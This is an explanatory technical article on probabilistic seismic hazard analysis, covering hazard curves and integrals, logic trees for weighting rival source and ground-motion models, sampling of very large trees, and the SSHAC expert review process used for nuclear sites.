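# Logic trees and the SSHAC expert process for weighting rival models in seismic hazard analysis

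## How a probabilistic seismic hazard study is calculated

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Engineers use it to decide how much shaking a nuclear power plant must withstand, and the US Geological Survey uses it for the hazard estimates behind American building codes. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, note that writers usually trace the method to Cornell's 1968 formulation, although Esteva supplied key elements of its modern form a year later.

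The calculation needs models of where earthquakes start, how large they are and how strongly they shake the ground. Specialists disagree about all three, and no one can show which models are right, so a large study runs the calculation many times. The rival models form the weighted branches of a diagram called a logic tree, and each run uses one set of models to produce one hazard curve. Experts choose the branches and their weights through a formal procedure named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC).

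### What the engineer receives

A hazard curve plots the annual frequency of exceedance, which is the expected number of times per year that shaking at the site passes a given level, against that level. Shaking is often measured as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated a hazard curve for the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, reported in its *Staff Assessment of Updated Seismic Hazard Information* (2023). The frequency falls steeply as the level rises, from about 1 in 950 per year for shaking above 0.1 g to about 1 in 4,400 above 0.2 g and about 1 in 1.2 million above 1 g.

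The return period is the reciprocal of the frequency, so a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year is a return period of 10,000 years. The term suggests a regularity that earthquakes do not have, and Baker (2008), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)*, suggests reporting rates instead. Analysts nearly always assume that earthquakes occur independently in time (a Poisson process), so the chance of at least one exceedance in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the annual frequency. Over 60 years, an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000 gives a chance of 0.6 percent. The assumption can fail where a single fault dominates the hazard, ruptures at fairly regular intervals and is already overdue.

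Engineers usually read the curve in the other direction, from a frequency to a level of shaking. At Vogtle, 1 in 10,000 per year corresponds to 0.27 g and 1 in 100,000 to 0.53 g. The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), a regulatory guide, calls for readings at these two frequencies and at 1 in a million. The agency's target is for significant permanent deformation of a plant's safety-related structures and equipment to begin no more often than about 1 in 100,000 per year. To meet it, designers multiply the 1-in-10,000 shaking by a factor that depends on the slope of the curve. If *A* is the ratio of the 1-in-100,000 shaking to the 1-in-10,000 shaking, the factor is the larger of 1 and 0.6*A*^0.8. At Vogtle, *A* is 1.98, the factor is 1.04, and the result is 0.277 g.

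Historical earthquake catalogs often cover only a few centuries, but an engineer would need thousands of years of records from the site to draw the hazard curve directly by counting how often shaking exceeded each level. Designing for the worst case doesn't avoid the problem, because a larger earthquake is nearly always conceivable. In parts of the eastern United States, where earthquakes do not line up with known faults, the worst case is a magnitude 7.5 or 8 directly under the site, however rare that may be. A single earthquake also produces very different shaking at similar distances. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded shaking from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, measured as the response of a simple structure that sways once per second.

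### The ingredients

The analyst begins by listing every source that could produce damaging shaking at the site. Some sources are mapped faults. Where no one can identify the faults, the analyst draws a zone and assumes earthquakes can occur anywhere inside it. Leaving out a source directly affects the calculated hazard. NRC slides from 2026 cite an agency report which found that the US national hazard model may lack some faults that contribute significantly to hazard in the western states.

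Each source then needs a rate and a distribution of magnitudes. The standard starting point is the Gutenberg–Richter law,

$$\log_{10} \lambda_m = a - bm$$

where λ_m is the number of earthquakes per year above magnitude *m*, *a* sets the overall level of activity, and *b* sets the balance between small and large events. Values of *b* are usually close to 1, which makes earthquakes ten times rarer for each step up in magnitude. Analysts normally cut the law off at a maximum magnitude, because a fault of finite size can only produce an earthquake of finite size, and they ignore events below about magnitude 5 as harmless to engineered structures. With *b* equal to 1 and limits of 5 and 8, about 44 percent of the earthquakes fall between 5 and 5.25, and fewer than 1 percent exceed 7. Some seismologists prefer a "characteristic" model for certain faults, in which one large magnitude recurs more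 often than Gutenberg–Richter predicts. Adopting it changes the magnitude distribution and nothing else in the calculation.

Distances are calculated from the geometry of the source and site, usually by assuming that an earthquake is equally likely anywhere on the source. For a site at the center of a circular zone of radius 100 km, the share of earthquakes within *r* km is *r*²/10,000, so 1 percent start within 10 km. These rates, magnitudes and locations make up the source model.

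A ground-motion model then turns magnitude and distance into shaking. Modern ones have dozens of coefficients, which their developers fit to thousands of recordings. Baker teaches with an obsolete one, published by Cornell and colleagues in 1979, because it fits on a line:

$$\ln(\text{median PGA}) = -0.152 + 0.859M - 1.803\ln(R + 25)$$

Here PGA is peak ground acceleration in g, *M* is magnitude and *R* is distance in kilometers. The equation gives only the median, which half of all recordings at that magnitude and distance will exceed. Around it lies the scatter, and the model must describe this too. The logarithm of the shaking follows a normal distribution closely, with a standard deviation σ of 0.57 in this model. One standard deviation above the median therefore means multiplying the shaking by e^0.57, or about 1.77. The probability that an earthquake of magnitude *m* at distance *r*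 exceeds a level *x* is

$$P(PGA > x \mid m, r) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln x - \ln(\text{median})}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

### The hazard integral

The full calculation multiplies these pieces together and sums over everything that could happen:

$$\lambda(IM > x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(M_i > m_{min}) \int_{m_{min}}^{m_{max}} \int_{0}^{r_{max}} P(IM > x \mid m, r)\, f_{M_i}(m)\, f_{R_i}(r)\, dr\, dm$$

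- *IM* is the intensity measure, meaning whichever measure of shaking the study uses, and *x* is the level in question.
- λ(*IM* > *x*) is the annual frequency of exceedance, one point on the hazard curve.
- *i* counts the sources, of which there are *n*.
- λ(*M_i* > *m_min*) is the number of earthquakes per year on source *i* above the minimum magnitude *m_min*.
- *P*(*IM* > *x* | *m*, *r*) is the probability from the ground-motion model.
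- *f_M* and *f_R* are the probability densities of magnitude and distance for source *i*.
- *m_max* and *r_max* are the largest magnitude and distance in the calculation.

The two densities can be multiplied only if magnitude and distance are independent; otherwise a joint density replaces the product. In practice, a computer divides magnitude and distance into small steps, adds up the terms, and repeats the sum for many values of *x* to trace the curve.

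Baker's simplest case has a single Fault A, 10 km from the site, which produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, at a rate of 0.01 per year. With one source, one magnitude and one distance, the sum and both integrals reduce to the earthquake rate times the probability of exceedance. The median ground motion is exp(−0.152 + 0.859 × 6.5 − 1.803 ln 35) = 0.376 g. Half the earthquakes produce shaking above the median, so the frequency of exceeding 0.376 g is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per year, a return period of 200 years. A level of 1 g is (0 + 0.979)/0.57 = 1.72 standard deviations above the median in logarithms. The probability of exceeding it is 0.043, so the frequency is 0.00043 per year, a return period of about 2,300 years.

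Without scatter, every earthquake on Fault A would shake the site at exactly 0.376 g, and the frequency of anything stronger would be zero. The whole upper part of this curve therefore comes from σ. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the curve gives the shaking that only one in a hundred of the fault's earthquakes exceeds, which is about 1.4 g, nearly four times the median. Cutting off the scatter at two standard deviations would cap the shaking at 1.17 g. The NRC guide warns against such shortcuts, citing a 2006 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and the Department of Energy that found no technical basis for truncating the distribution at a set number of standard deviations below the limit implied by the strength of the rock. Baker agrees that some physical limit almost certainly exists, but thinks it matters only for structures designed for extreme motions, such as nuclear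 waste repositories.

### Why sources add

A second fault, Fault B, lies 20 km away and produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at a rate of 0.002 per year, with a median ground motion of 0.564 g at the site. The arithmetic for each fault is the same as before, and the two frequencies add.

| Shaking above | Fault A, per year | Fault B, per year | Total, per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
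| 0.376 g | 0.00500 | 0.00152 | 0.00652 | about 150 years |
| 1 g | 0.000430 | 0.000316 | 0.000746 | about 1,340 years |

The two faults' exceedance rates add because both faults exist. Each fault can cause exceedances at the site, so the total expected number per year is the sum of the expected numbers from each fault. Averaging the rates for 0.376 g would give 0.00326 per year, which is lower than the rate for Fault A alone and would wrongly imply that discovering Fault B made the site safer.

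Analysts add the frequencies from different faults, but they take a weighted average of the frequencies from rival models of the same fault. Suppose one geologist puts Fault A's earthquake rate at 0.01 per year and another puts it at 0.005. Their frequencies of exceeding 0.376 g are 0.005 and 0.0025 per year. Adding these would be wrong because the fault has only one long-run rate, and the total, 0.0075, matches neither geologist's view. Much of the later argument about logic trees depends on this distinction between adding and averaging.

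In the table, Fault B ruptures a fifth as often as Fault A, yet it contributes 23 percent of the total exceedance rate at 0.376 g and 42 percent at 1 g, and above about 1.5 g it contributes more than A. A similar shift occurs within a single source that produces a range of magnitudes. Baker takes a source 10 km away that produces 0.02 earthquakes per year between magnitudes 5 and 8, with *b* equal to 1. Events of magnitude 6.5 and above are only 3 percent of its earthquakes but cause about a tenth of the exceedances of 0.2 g and roughly three-quarters of the exceedances of 1 g. At the low exceedance frequencies that concern nuclear engineers, the result therefore depends mostly on large earthquakes, which have the fewest records. At Vogtle, sources of repeated large earthquakes contribute more to the 1-in-10,000 shaking than the background zones do, although the plant stands inside one of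 those zones. The closest such source is near Charleston, South Carolina, where a destructive earthquake struck in 1886.

### Aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty

The integral covers everything random in the calculation so far, including when the next earthquake comes, how large it is, where it starts, and how far its shaking departs from the median. Seismologists call this aleatory variability, the scatter from event to event that remains within a given model. It gives a single hazard curve its shape. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including about which model to use, and it produces a family of curves. Zanetti and colleagues divide it into uncertainty about the values of parameters such as *a* and *b* and uncertainty about the form of the equations. More data can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory variability.

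SSHAC's 1997 report made it standard practice to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, but it conceded that the division is somewhat arbitrary and cited the statisticians de Finetti and DeGroot for the view that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in the National Academies' review of the report, illustrates the problem with a site in the eastern United States. One analyst models earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a zone, while another assumes an uncertain number of faults, each with an unknown position, extent and state of stress. Both know equally little, and their average hazard comes out about the same. But the first model treats most of the ignorance as aleatory, while the second treats it as epistemic and produces a much wider family of hazard curves. The chapter concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless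 one accepts that all the uncertainty is epistemic. It compares this to a coin toss, where the uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, yet no rational person would change a bet.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. Ground-motion scatter is a borderline case by that test. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance shake a site differently partly because magnitude and distance are crude summaries of a complicated rupture and path through the earth. Baker grants that more detailed knowledge might reduce the scatter, but after 40 years of refinement sees little hope of a significant reduction soon, and treats it as inherent. The size of the scatter is also uncertain, because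 analysts estimate σ from a finite set of recordings. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* makes the general point that any model of aleatory uncertainty built from data is itself epistemic. A seismologist can therefore include the scatter in the integral and still be unsure whether 0.57 is the right value for σ.

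## Logic trees: branches, weights and the family of hazard curves

Kulkarni, Youngs and Coppersmith introduced the logic tree to seismic hazard analysis in *Assessment of Confidence Intervals for Results of Seismic Exposure Evaluation*, a paper for the 1984 World Conference on Earthquake Engineering in San Francisco. Analysts still use logic trees mainly to put a range around a hazard result. Accounts of the method's origin differ slightly. *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for the open-source hazard program OpenQuake, credits the 1984 paper, while Musson, in *Joint solution of seismicity parameters for seismic source zones*, credits a 1986 paper by Coppersmith and Youngs.

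### Nodes, branches and end branches

Each node of a logic tree represents one uncertain choice, such as which source model to use or what maximum magnitude to assign to a fault. The branches are the alternatives, and each has a branch weight between 0 and 1. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the weight as reflecting the experts' relative confidence in that alternative. The weights at a node must sum to 1 because calculating the mean hazard treats them as probabilities, although specialists disagree about whether they are probabilities.

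The alternatives should also be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one of them holds. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees meet this requirement. Exhaustiveness is the harder condition to meet because it requires the experts to have thought of every possibility.

A path that takes one branch at every node, from the root of the tree to a tip, is an end branch. It supplies a complete set of inputs to the hazard integral and so yields one hazard curve. Its weight is the product of the weights along the path:

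$$W = w(b_1) \times w(b_2 \mid b_1) \times w(b_3 \mid b_1, b_2) \times \dots$$

Here *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the branches on the path, and the vertical bar means "given". Both the weights and the choices at a node may therefore depend on earlier choices. For example, if a team gives a weight of 0.7 to a fault being active and 0.3 to it being inactive, only the active branch needs further nodes for slip rate and maximum magnitude. Analysts therefore usually start with general questions and move to specific ones, as the US Department of Energy (DOE) described in a 1995 standard.

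OpenQuake's user guide, *Logic Trees*, gives a small example with two base source models, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with 0.4. Three alternative sets of additional sources go with A, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and two other sets go with B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The tree has five end branches, with weights of 0.36, 0.12, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.16, which again sum to 1. The program also lets a ground-motion model carry different weights for different measures of shaking, which its developers added for Canada's fifth-generation hazard model. A model that is not valid for slow swaying can then get a weight of zero for that measure and keep its weight for peak acceleration.

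### A tree with six end branches

In an invented example, the experts have two source models, S1 (weight 0.6) and S2 (0.4), and three ground-motion models, G1 (0.3), G2 (0.4) and G3 (0.3). S2 gives twice the frequency of damaging earthquakes that S1 does. With G2, the annual frequency of exceeding 0.3 g at the site is 1 × 10⁻⁴ under S1 and 2 × 10⁻⁴ under S2. G1 predicts weaker shaking and multiplies these frequencies by 0.3, while G3 predicts stronger shaking and multiplies them by 4. The table lists the six end branches from the lowest frequency to the highest.

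| End branch | Weight | Frequency of exceeding 0.3 g (10⁻⁴ per year) | Cumulative weight | Weight × frequency | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, G1 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.054 | 2% |
| S2, G1 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.072 | 3% |
| S1, G2 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.240 | 10% |
| S2, G2 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.320 | 14% |
| S1, G3 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.720 | 30% |
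| S2, G3 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 41% |

The mean hazard is the sum of the fifth column, 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about once in 4,200 years. No end branch has this value. Each fractile is the frequency at which the cumulative weight first reaches the chosen level, so the median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the 85th percentile is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. OpenQuake instead interpolates between the points, and linear interpolation gives 0.93 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.67 × 10⁻⁴. The difference matters for a tree of six branches but mostly disappears when there are thousands.

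The mean is more than twice the median because the frequencies are skewed toward high values. The end branch at 8.0 has 12 percent of the weight but contributes 41 percent of the mean. If the experts dropped it and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, the mean would fall by a third, to 1.60, while the median and the 85th percentile would stay at 1.0 and 4.0. The choice of statistic also affects the design, because the 1-in-10,000 shaking at this site is exactly 0.3 g by the median but stronger by the mean.

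A full study repeats this calculation at every level of shaking and joins the results into a mean hazard curve and a set of fractile curves. The NRC asks for at least the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th percentiles. The ranking of the branches by hazard can change from one level to the next, so the 85th-percentile curve may not follow a single end branch along its whole length.

### How a logic tree differs from an event tree

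Engineers also use event trees, which look much like logic trees, to trace what might follow from a malfunction. Their branches are chance outcomes. A backup pump, for example, starts on most occasions and fails on a few. One could draw the hazard integral this way, with branches for an earthquake's magnitude, its distance, and whether its shaking exceeds 0.3 g. Multiplying along each path that ends in exceedance and adding the results gives a single annual frequency.

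A logic tree assumes that only one branch at each node is correct, and that it is correct every year. If S2 and G3 are the correct models, the plant faces a frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for its whole life, and the other five branches have no effect on it. Suppose instead that the region switched at random between the S1 and S2 rates, spending 60 percent of years at the S1 rate, and that each earthquake shook the ground as G1, G2 or G3 predicts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The site's frequency would then be exactly 2.37 × 10⁻⁴, with no uncertainty. The two situations have the same mean, so readers cannot tell them apart if a report gives only the mean.

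Analysts can sometimes put an uncertainty in either the logic tree or the hazard integral, as with the eastern US site. Moving it from the tree into the integral shrinks the family of curves, even though the analysts know no more than before.

### Turning a continuous uncertainty into three branches

S1 and S2 are separate theories, but many uncertain inputs are numbers that could fall anywhere in a range, such as the maximum magnitude of a fault or the *b* in the Gutenberg–Richter law. A tree can include only a few values of each, so the analyst has to pick values and weights that together represent the whole distribution. *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* applies this requirement to logic trees in general.

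A common method takes the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the distribution as branches and gives them weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. Suppose experts describe a fault's maximum magnitude by a normal distribution with a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The three branches are 6.51, 7.0 and 7.49. Their weighted mean is 7.0, and their variance is 2 × 0.185 × 0.493² = 0.090, the same as that of the original distribution. The outer weights are large for points so far out because each outer branch has to represent everything on its side of the distribution that the middle branch doesn't.

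The recipe comes from outside seismology. The statisticians Pearson and Tukey found the weights as a formula for estimating a mean, and Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, proposed using them to replace an entire distribution in decision trees. They tested the method against others on 78 beta distributions, which have a bounded range and can be symmetrical or strongly skewed. Its estimate of the mean was off by less than 0.1 percent in the worst case and by about 0.02 percent on average. Its average absolute error was more than a thousand times smaller than that of the formula then popular for project schedules, which uses the most likely value and the two extremes. For the variance, it was nearly as accurate as the best formula they tried.

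Other three-point rules are still in use. According to *Reexamining Discrete Approximations*, oil and gas companies usually take the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with weights of either 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 or 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and each company tends to stick to one set. For a normal distribution, the first set reproduces 98.5 percent of the variance and the second only 82 percent. The weights on G1, G2 and G3 match the first set, so one could read the three models as the low, middle and high points of a single continuous uncertainty about ground motion.

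Three branches that approximate the distribution of an input well may approximate the hazard poorly, because the hazard can depend steeply on the input. Suppose the natural logarithm of the exceedance frequency has a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is 1, the 95th percentile is about 5 times the median, and three branches give a mean frequency 1.5 percent too low. If the standard deviation is 2, the 95th percentile is 27 times the median, and the three branches give a mean 24 percent too low. The error is larger because the top 5 percent of the distribution now contributes 64 percent of the true mean, and the tree has no branch there.

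Fractiles are inaccurate even in the mild case. With one such node, the bottom two branches have a cumulative weight of 0.815, so the tree's 85th percentile is the 95th percentile of the frequency. Combining several nodes reduces this error by producing many intermediate values, but the error is still a reason to be wary of fractiles from very small trees.

Analysts can avoid the problem by keeping the continuous distributions and drawing random values from them. Musson notes that this removes the partly subjective choice of a weight for each branch, though the analyst must still choose the shape of the distribution. DOE's 1995 standard treats logic trees and simulation from continuous distributions as equally acceptable for estimating the mean hazard. Annaka and Yashiro (2000) combined the two in a tree for Japan, with discrete branches at some nodes and continuous distributions at others,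 and evaluated it by random sampling.

### One choice for all sources, or one for each

A region may have dozens of faults and zones, and the analyst must decide whether one choice at a node applies to all of them or each gets its own. OpenQuake applies a set of branches to every source by default, but a user can restrict it to named sources, one type of source, or one type of tectonic region.

The decision leaves the mean alone and changes the spread. Take S1 and suppose that two zones each contribute half of its base frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁴. If one ground-motion choice covers both zones, the total is 0.3, 1 or 4, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If each zone has its own choice, there are nine combinations, some of which give the same total:

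| Total frequency (10⁻⁴ per year) | One choice for both zones | Separate choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | – | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2.15 | – | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | – | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The mean is 1.69 either way. With separate choices, the weight on the highest total falls from 0.30 to 0.09, because both zones must now have G3, and the standard deviation falls from 1.54 to 1.09. For *n* equal zones, the standard deviation is 1.54 divided by the square root of *n*. With ten zones it would be 0.49, and the chance that all ten have G3 would be about 6 in a million. Treating a shared uncertainty as separate therefore makes the results look far more certain than the experts are, and the error grows as more small sources are added.

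Whether several sources should share one branch choice depends on what the experts are unsure about. If they are unsure how efficiently a region's crust carries seismic waves, one choice should cover every source in the region, because the answer is the same for all of them. The slip rates of two unconnected faults can be chosen separately, because an error in one is little evidence of an error in the other. Many cases fall in between. For example, two slip rates may look independent, but their errors may be related if the same geologist estimated both by the same dating method.

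Two inputs to a single source can also depend on each other. Analysts estimate *a* and *b* in the Gutenberg–Richter law from the same catalog of earthquakes, so a higher value of one usually goes with a higher value of the other. OpenQuake can therefore treat them as a pair. One of its demonstration models gives a source the pairs 4.6 and 1.1, 4.5 and 1.0, and 4.4 and 0.9. The rate of earthquakes above magnitude 5 then ranges from 0.13 to 0.79 per year, a factor of 6. Combining every *a* with every *b* would widen the range to between 0.08 and 1.26, a factor of 16, by adding combinations that the catalog does not support.

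Dependence also changes the mean when one input multiplies another, as the ground-motion models multiply the source models' frequencies in the six-branch example. Suppose S2 gets its higher earthquake rate by assigning large magnitudes to old earthquakes that people felt over a wide area. Under G3, smaller earthquakes would explain the same reports, so an expert who accepts S2 has reason to doubt G3. The weights on G1, G2 and G3 might then be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after S1, and 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15 after S2. The overall weights on the ground-motion models remain 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but the weight on the end branch at 8.0 drops from 0.12 to 0.06, and the mean drops from 2.37 to 2.14.

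### Trees with too many branches to calculate

If every choice at one node can be combined with every choice at the others, the number of end branches is the product of the number of branches at each node. Ten nodes with three branches each give 59,049 end branches, and twenty give 3.5 billion. The count grows fastest when each source has its own choices. The OpenQuake demonstration with the paired values of *a* and *b* has two sources, each with one node for three pairs and another for three maximum magnitudes. Each source has 9 combinations, so the two together have 81. South Africa's national model in OpenQuake's collection has 3,194,799,993,706,229,268,480 branches. A computer that calculated a million hazard curves every second would need about 100 million years to finish them. The Swiss PEGASOS study, in which each expert built a separate tree, had 10²⁶ combinations.

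The NRC cautions that a large tree does not necessarily cover the experts' uncertainty well. A thousand branches that give nearly the same hazard widen the range less than two branches that give different hazards. Large trees also make mistakes in entering the models more likely, and their long run times limit how many variations the team can try before it settles on its weights.

Some branches are redundant at any one site. The ground-motion tree for the SHARE model of Europe covers seven tectonic settings and has 1,280 combinations for a single source model. A site affected only by ordinary shallow earthquakes in active and stable crust needs 20 of them. The rest duplicate their results, because the choice of an equation for deep earthquakes makes no difference where there are none.

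A second way to reduce computation is to calculate each source separately, because the exceedance frequencies of different sources add. The two sources in the OpenQuake demonstration need 9 + 9 = 18 calculations, and adding the results gives all 81 totals. South Africa's tree for its 22 sources has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ combinations even without the ground-motion models, but OpenQuake can store the information needed to build them in 186 components.

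DiCaprio, Chamberlain and colleagues (2024) used the same idea for New Zealand's national model, as they describe in *Calculation Method for Large Seismic Hazard Models and the 2022 Revision*. The model has 324 source branches and 3,024 ground-motion branches, which make 979,776 combinations, and they needed results for 3,774 locations and 18 types of ground. Their first attempts ran out of time and memory. They then calculated crustal and subduction-zone earthquakes in 49 separate runs, stored the curves, and added them in every permitted combination. This gave them the complete family of curves without sampling, and they could change the weights without recalculating the hazard. They list 36 branches for the crust and 9 for each of two subduction zones, which would make 2,916 source branches if all of them combined freely. Since 324 is 36 × 9, they seem to have made one choice for both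 subduction zones.

Calculating every combination is still impossible for a tree like South Africa's, so analysts sample it. The program lays the branches of a node end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its weight, and draws a random number to pick one. In the six-branch example, a first number below 0.6 selects S1. A second below 0.3 selects G1, one between 0.3 and 0.7 selects G2, and anything higher selects G3. Repeating this at every node produces one path, and the analyst calculates a few hundred or a few thousand paths instead of the whole tree. Since the draws already reflect the weights, each sampled path counts equally in the mean and fractiles.

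The error of the sampled mean depends on the spread of the results and the number of draws, and hardly at all on the size of the tree. The six frequencies in the example have a standard deviation of 2.43, so the typical error in the mean is 0.24, or 10 percent, with 100 draws and 1 percent with 10,000. These errors would be the same for a tree with 10²¹ branches and the same spread. However, sampling can miss rare branches. A path with a weight of 0.001 has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 100 draws, and if its frequency is very high, the sample will usually understate the mean.

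Latin hypercube sampling reduces the error by spreading the draws evenly. For 100 draws, it splits the line at each node into 100 equal parts and takes one number from each. OpenQuake's guide compares the two methods on a tree whose first node has branches X and Y (weights 0.4 and 0.6), followed by branches A, B and C (weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5).

| Path | Expected number in 100 draws | Plain random sampling | Latin hypercube sampling |
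|---|---|---|---|
| X, A | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| X, B | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| X, C | 20 | 24 | 19 |
| Y, A | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Y, B | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Y, C | 30 | 26 | 31 |

Either method can also ignore the weights when picking branches and apply them afterward, when calculating the mean and fractiles. The 8.0 end branch would then be drawn about once in six draws instead of once in eight, which helps when an unlikely branch has a large effect. However, the computer spends more of its time on branches with little weight.

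The mean can often be calculated without sampling. Because frequencies add across sources, the mean of the total is the sum of the sources' means, whether or not their uncertainties are linked. In the six-branch example, the ground-motion weights are the same after S1 and S2, so the mean is the average source frequency, 1.4, times the average ground-motion factor, 1.69. The median and the 85th percentile cannot be calculated this way, and the NRC describes them as the more onerous part of the calculation. An analyst can replace a large tree with a smaller one that has nearly the same distribution of earthquake rates and ground motions, but only a run of the full tree can confirm that the smaller tree preserves the fractiles. The NRC discourages simply pruning branches, since this can weaken the experts' ownership of the models.

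## The SSHAC process: who does what, and in what order

In the 1980s, two studies used panels of experts to calculate the seismic hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, covering 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, did the other. The experts within each study disagreed with one another, and the two studies' mean hazards for the same plants differed significantly, which fed disputes over how much shaking to design for.

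The NRC, DOE and EPRI then sponsored a committee of seven, including Cornell, to work out how such studies should use experts. After four years, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that results differed because of procedure rather than technical matters. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, explain that Livermore and EPRI had differed in how they questioned their experts and combined the answers.

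Procedure alone can change the result. In the six-branch example, a study that asked the experts only for their preferred ground-motion model would use G2 and get a mean hazard of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Asking the same experts to weight all three models would give 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 69 percent higher.

The committee's remedy was to make the experts talk to each other. In a SSHAC study, the experts share one database, hear others defend the rival models, challenge each other and change their minds. Conventional expert elicitation assumes that each expert already holds a probability for the quantity in question, and the interviewer tries to extract it while keeping the experts independent. Hanks and colleagues consider the two methods so different that they advise against calling the SSHAC process expert elicitation.

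### From the 1997 report to the 2018 guide

The 1997 report (NUREG/CR-6372) set out the four study levels and the main roles. Little project experience existed when it was written, and it focused mostly on Level 4. The NRC later asked the US Geological Survey to collect lessons from the first large studies. Hanks and colleagues reported those lessons after three workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers.

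The second guide, NUREG-2117, the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), was a companion to the 1997 report and explained how to run the two higher levels. The third, NUREG-2213 (2018), can be used on its own. The NRC recommends it for all new studies but did not withdraw the earlier two.

The 2018 guide lists five features that every SSHAC study must have:

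- defined roles for all participants
- an objective evaluation of all relevant data, models and methods
- integration of the results into models that express the uncertainty
- documentation detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis
- independent peer review throughout the project

The NRC thinks that many, perhaps most, seismic hazard studies would not qualify at any level by this standard. The guide also made Level 1 stricter. Hanks and colleagues had described a Level 1 study as usually the work of a single analyst, with a review near the end. It now requires a small team and at least two reviewers, who comment while the work is under way.

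The 2018 guide also sets out how to decide whether an old study is still good enough. A small team first carries out a Level 1 study with the latest information and compares it with the old one. The owner can then keep the old study unchanged, revise one part of it, replace it, or adapt a regional study to a particular site.

These guides are advisory. In its 2007 regulatory guide, the NRC accepts the SSHAC process as a way to meet its requirements, but a project can follow every step and still not be approved.

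### What the experts try to capture

The 1997 committee set the experts the goal of representing the views of the "informed technical community", a hypothetical group of all the field's specialists who had studied the project's database and joined its discussions. Hanks and colleagues call the concept a continuing problem for participants. Nobody belongs to the community when a project begins, and only the project's experts belong to it at the end, so the team had to estimate what other specialists would think if they had the same information.

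By 2018 the NRC had changed the goal to capturing the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. In the six-branch example, the center is the median, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, the range runs from 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, and the branch weights give the body.

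Under the new wording, the experts judge what the evidence can support and no longer have to predict what their colleagues would believe. They must still consider every relevant model from the wider field. They can leave out a published model if they explain why, and build new models if the published ones cover too narrow a range.

### Who does what

| Role | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents a data set, including its gaps and errors | Does not argue for a model |
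| Proponent expert | Argues for a model and answers challenges to it | Has no say in the weights |
| Evaluator | Tests the data and models from the whole field | Must judge their own models like anyone else's |
| Integrator | Builds the logic tree and sets the weights | Must justify every choice |
| Peer reviewer | Checks the procedure and the technical reasoning | Does not choose models or weights |
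| Hazard analyst | Runs the calculations | Does not fill gaps in the team's instructions |
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and specifies its outputs | Does not intervene in the technical work |

In a Level 3 study, the same people act first as evaluators and then as integrators. They form technical integration teams, usually one for source models and another for ground-motion models. Each team takes intellectual ownership of its model, so every member must be ready to defend all of it.

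Separating proponents from evaluators matters most. A scientist who has spent years on a model can explain it better than anyone else but is a poor judge of how much weight it deserves. Hanks and colleagues note that many earth scientists built their reputations by proving others wrong, and that such people do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators. If a team member repeatedly favors one side, the team's leader must raise the problem and, if it continues, remove the member.

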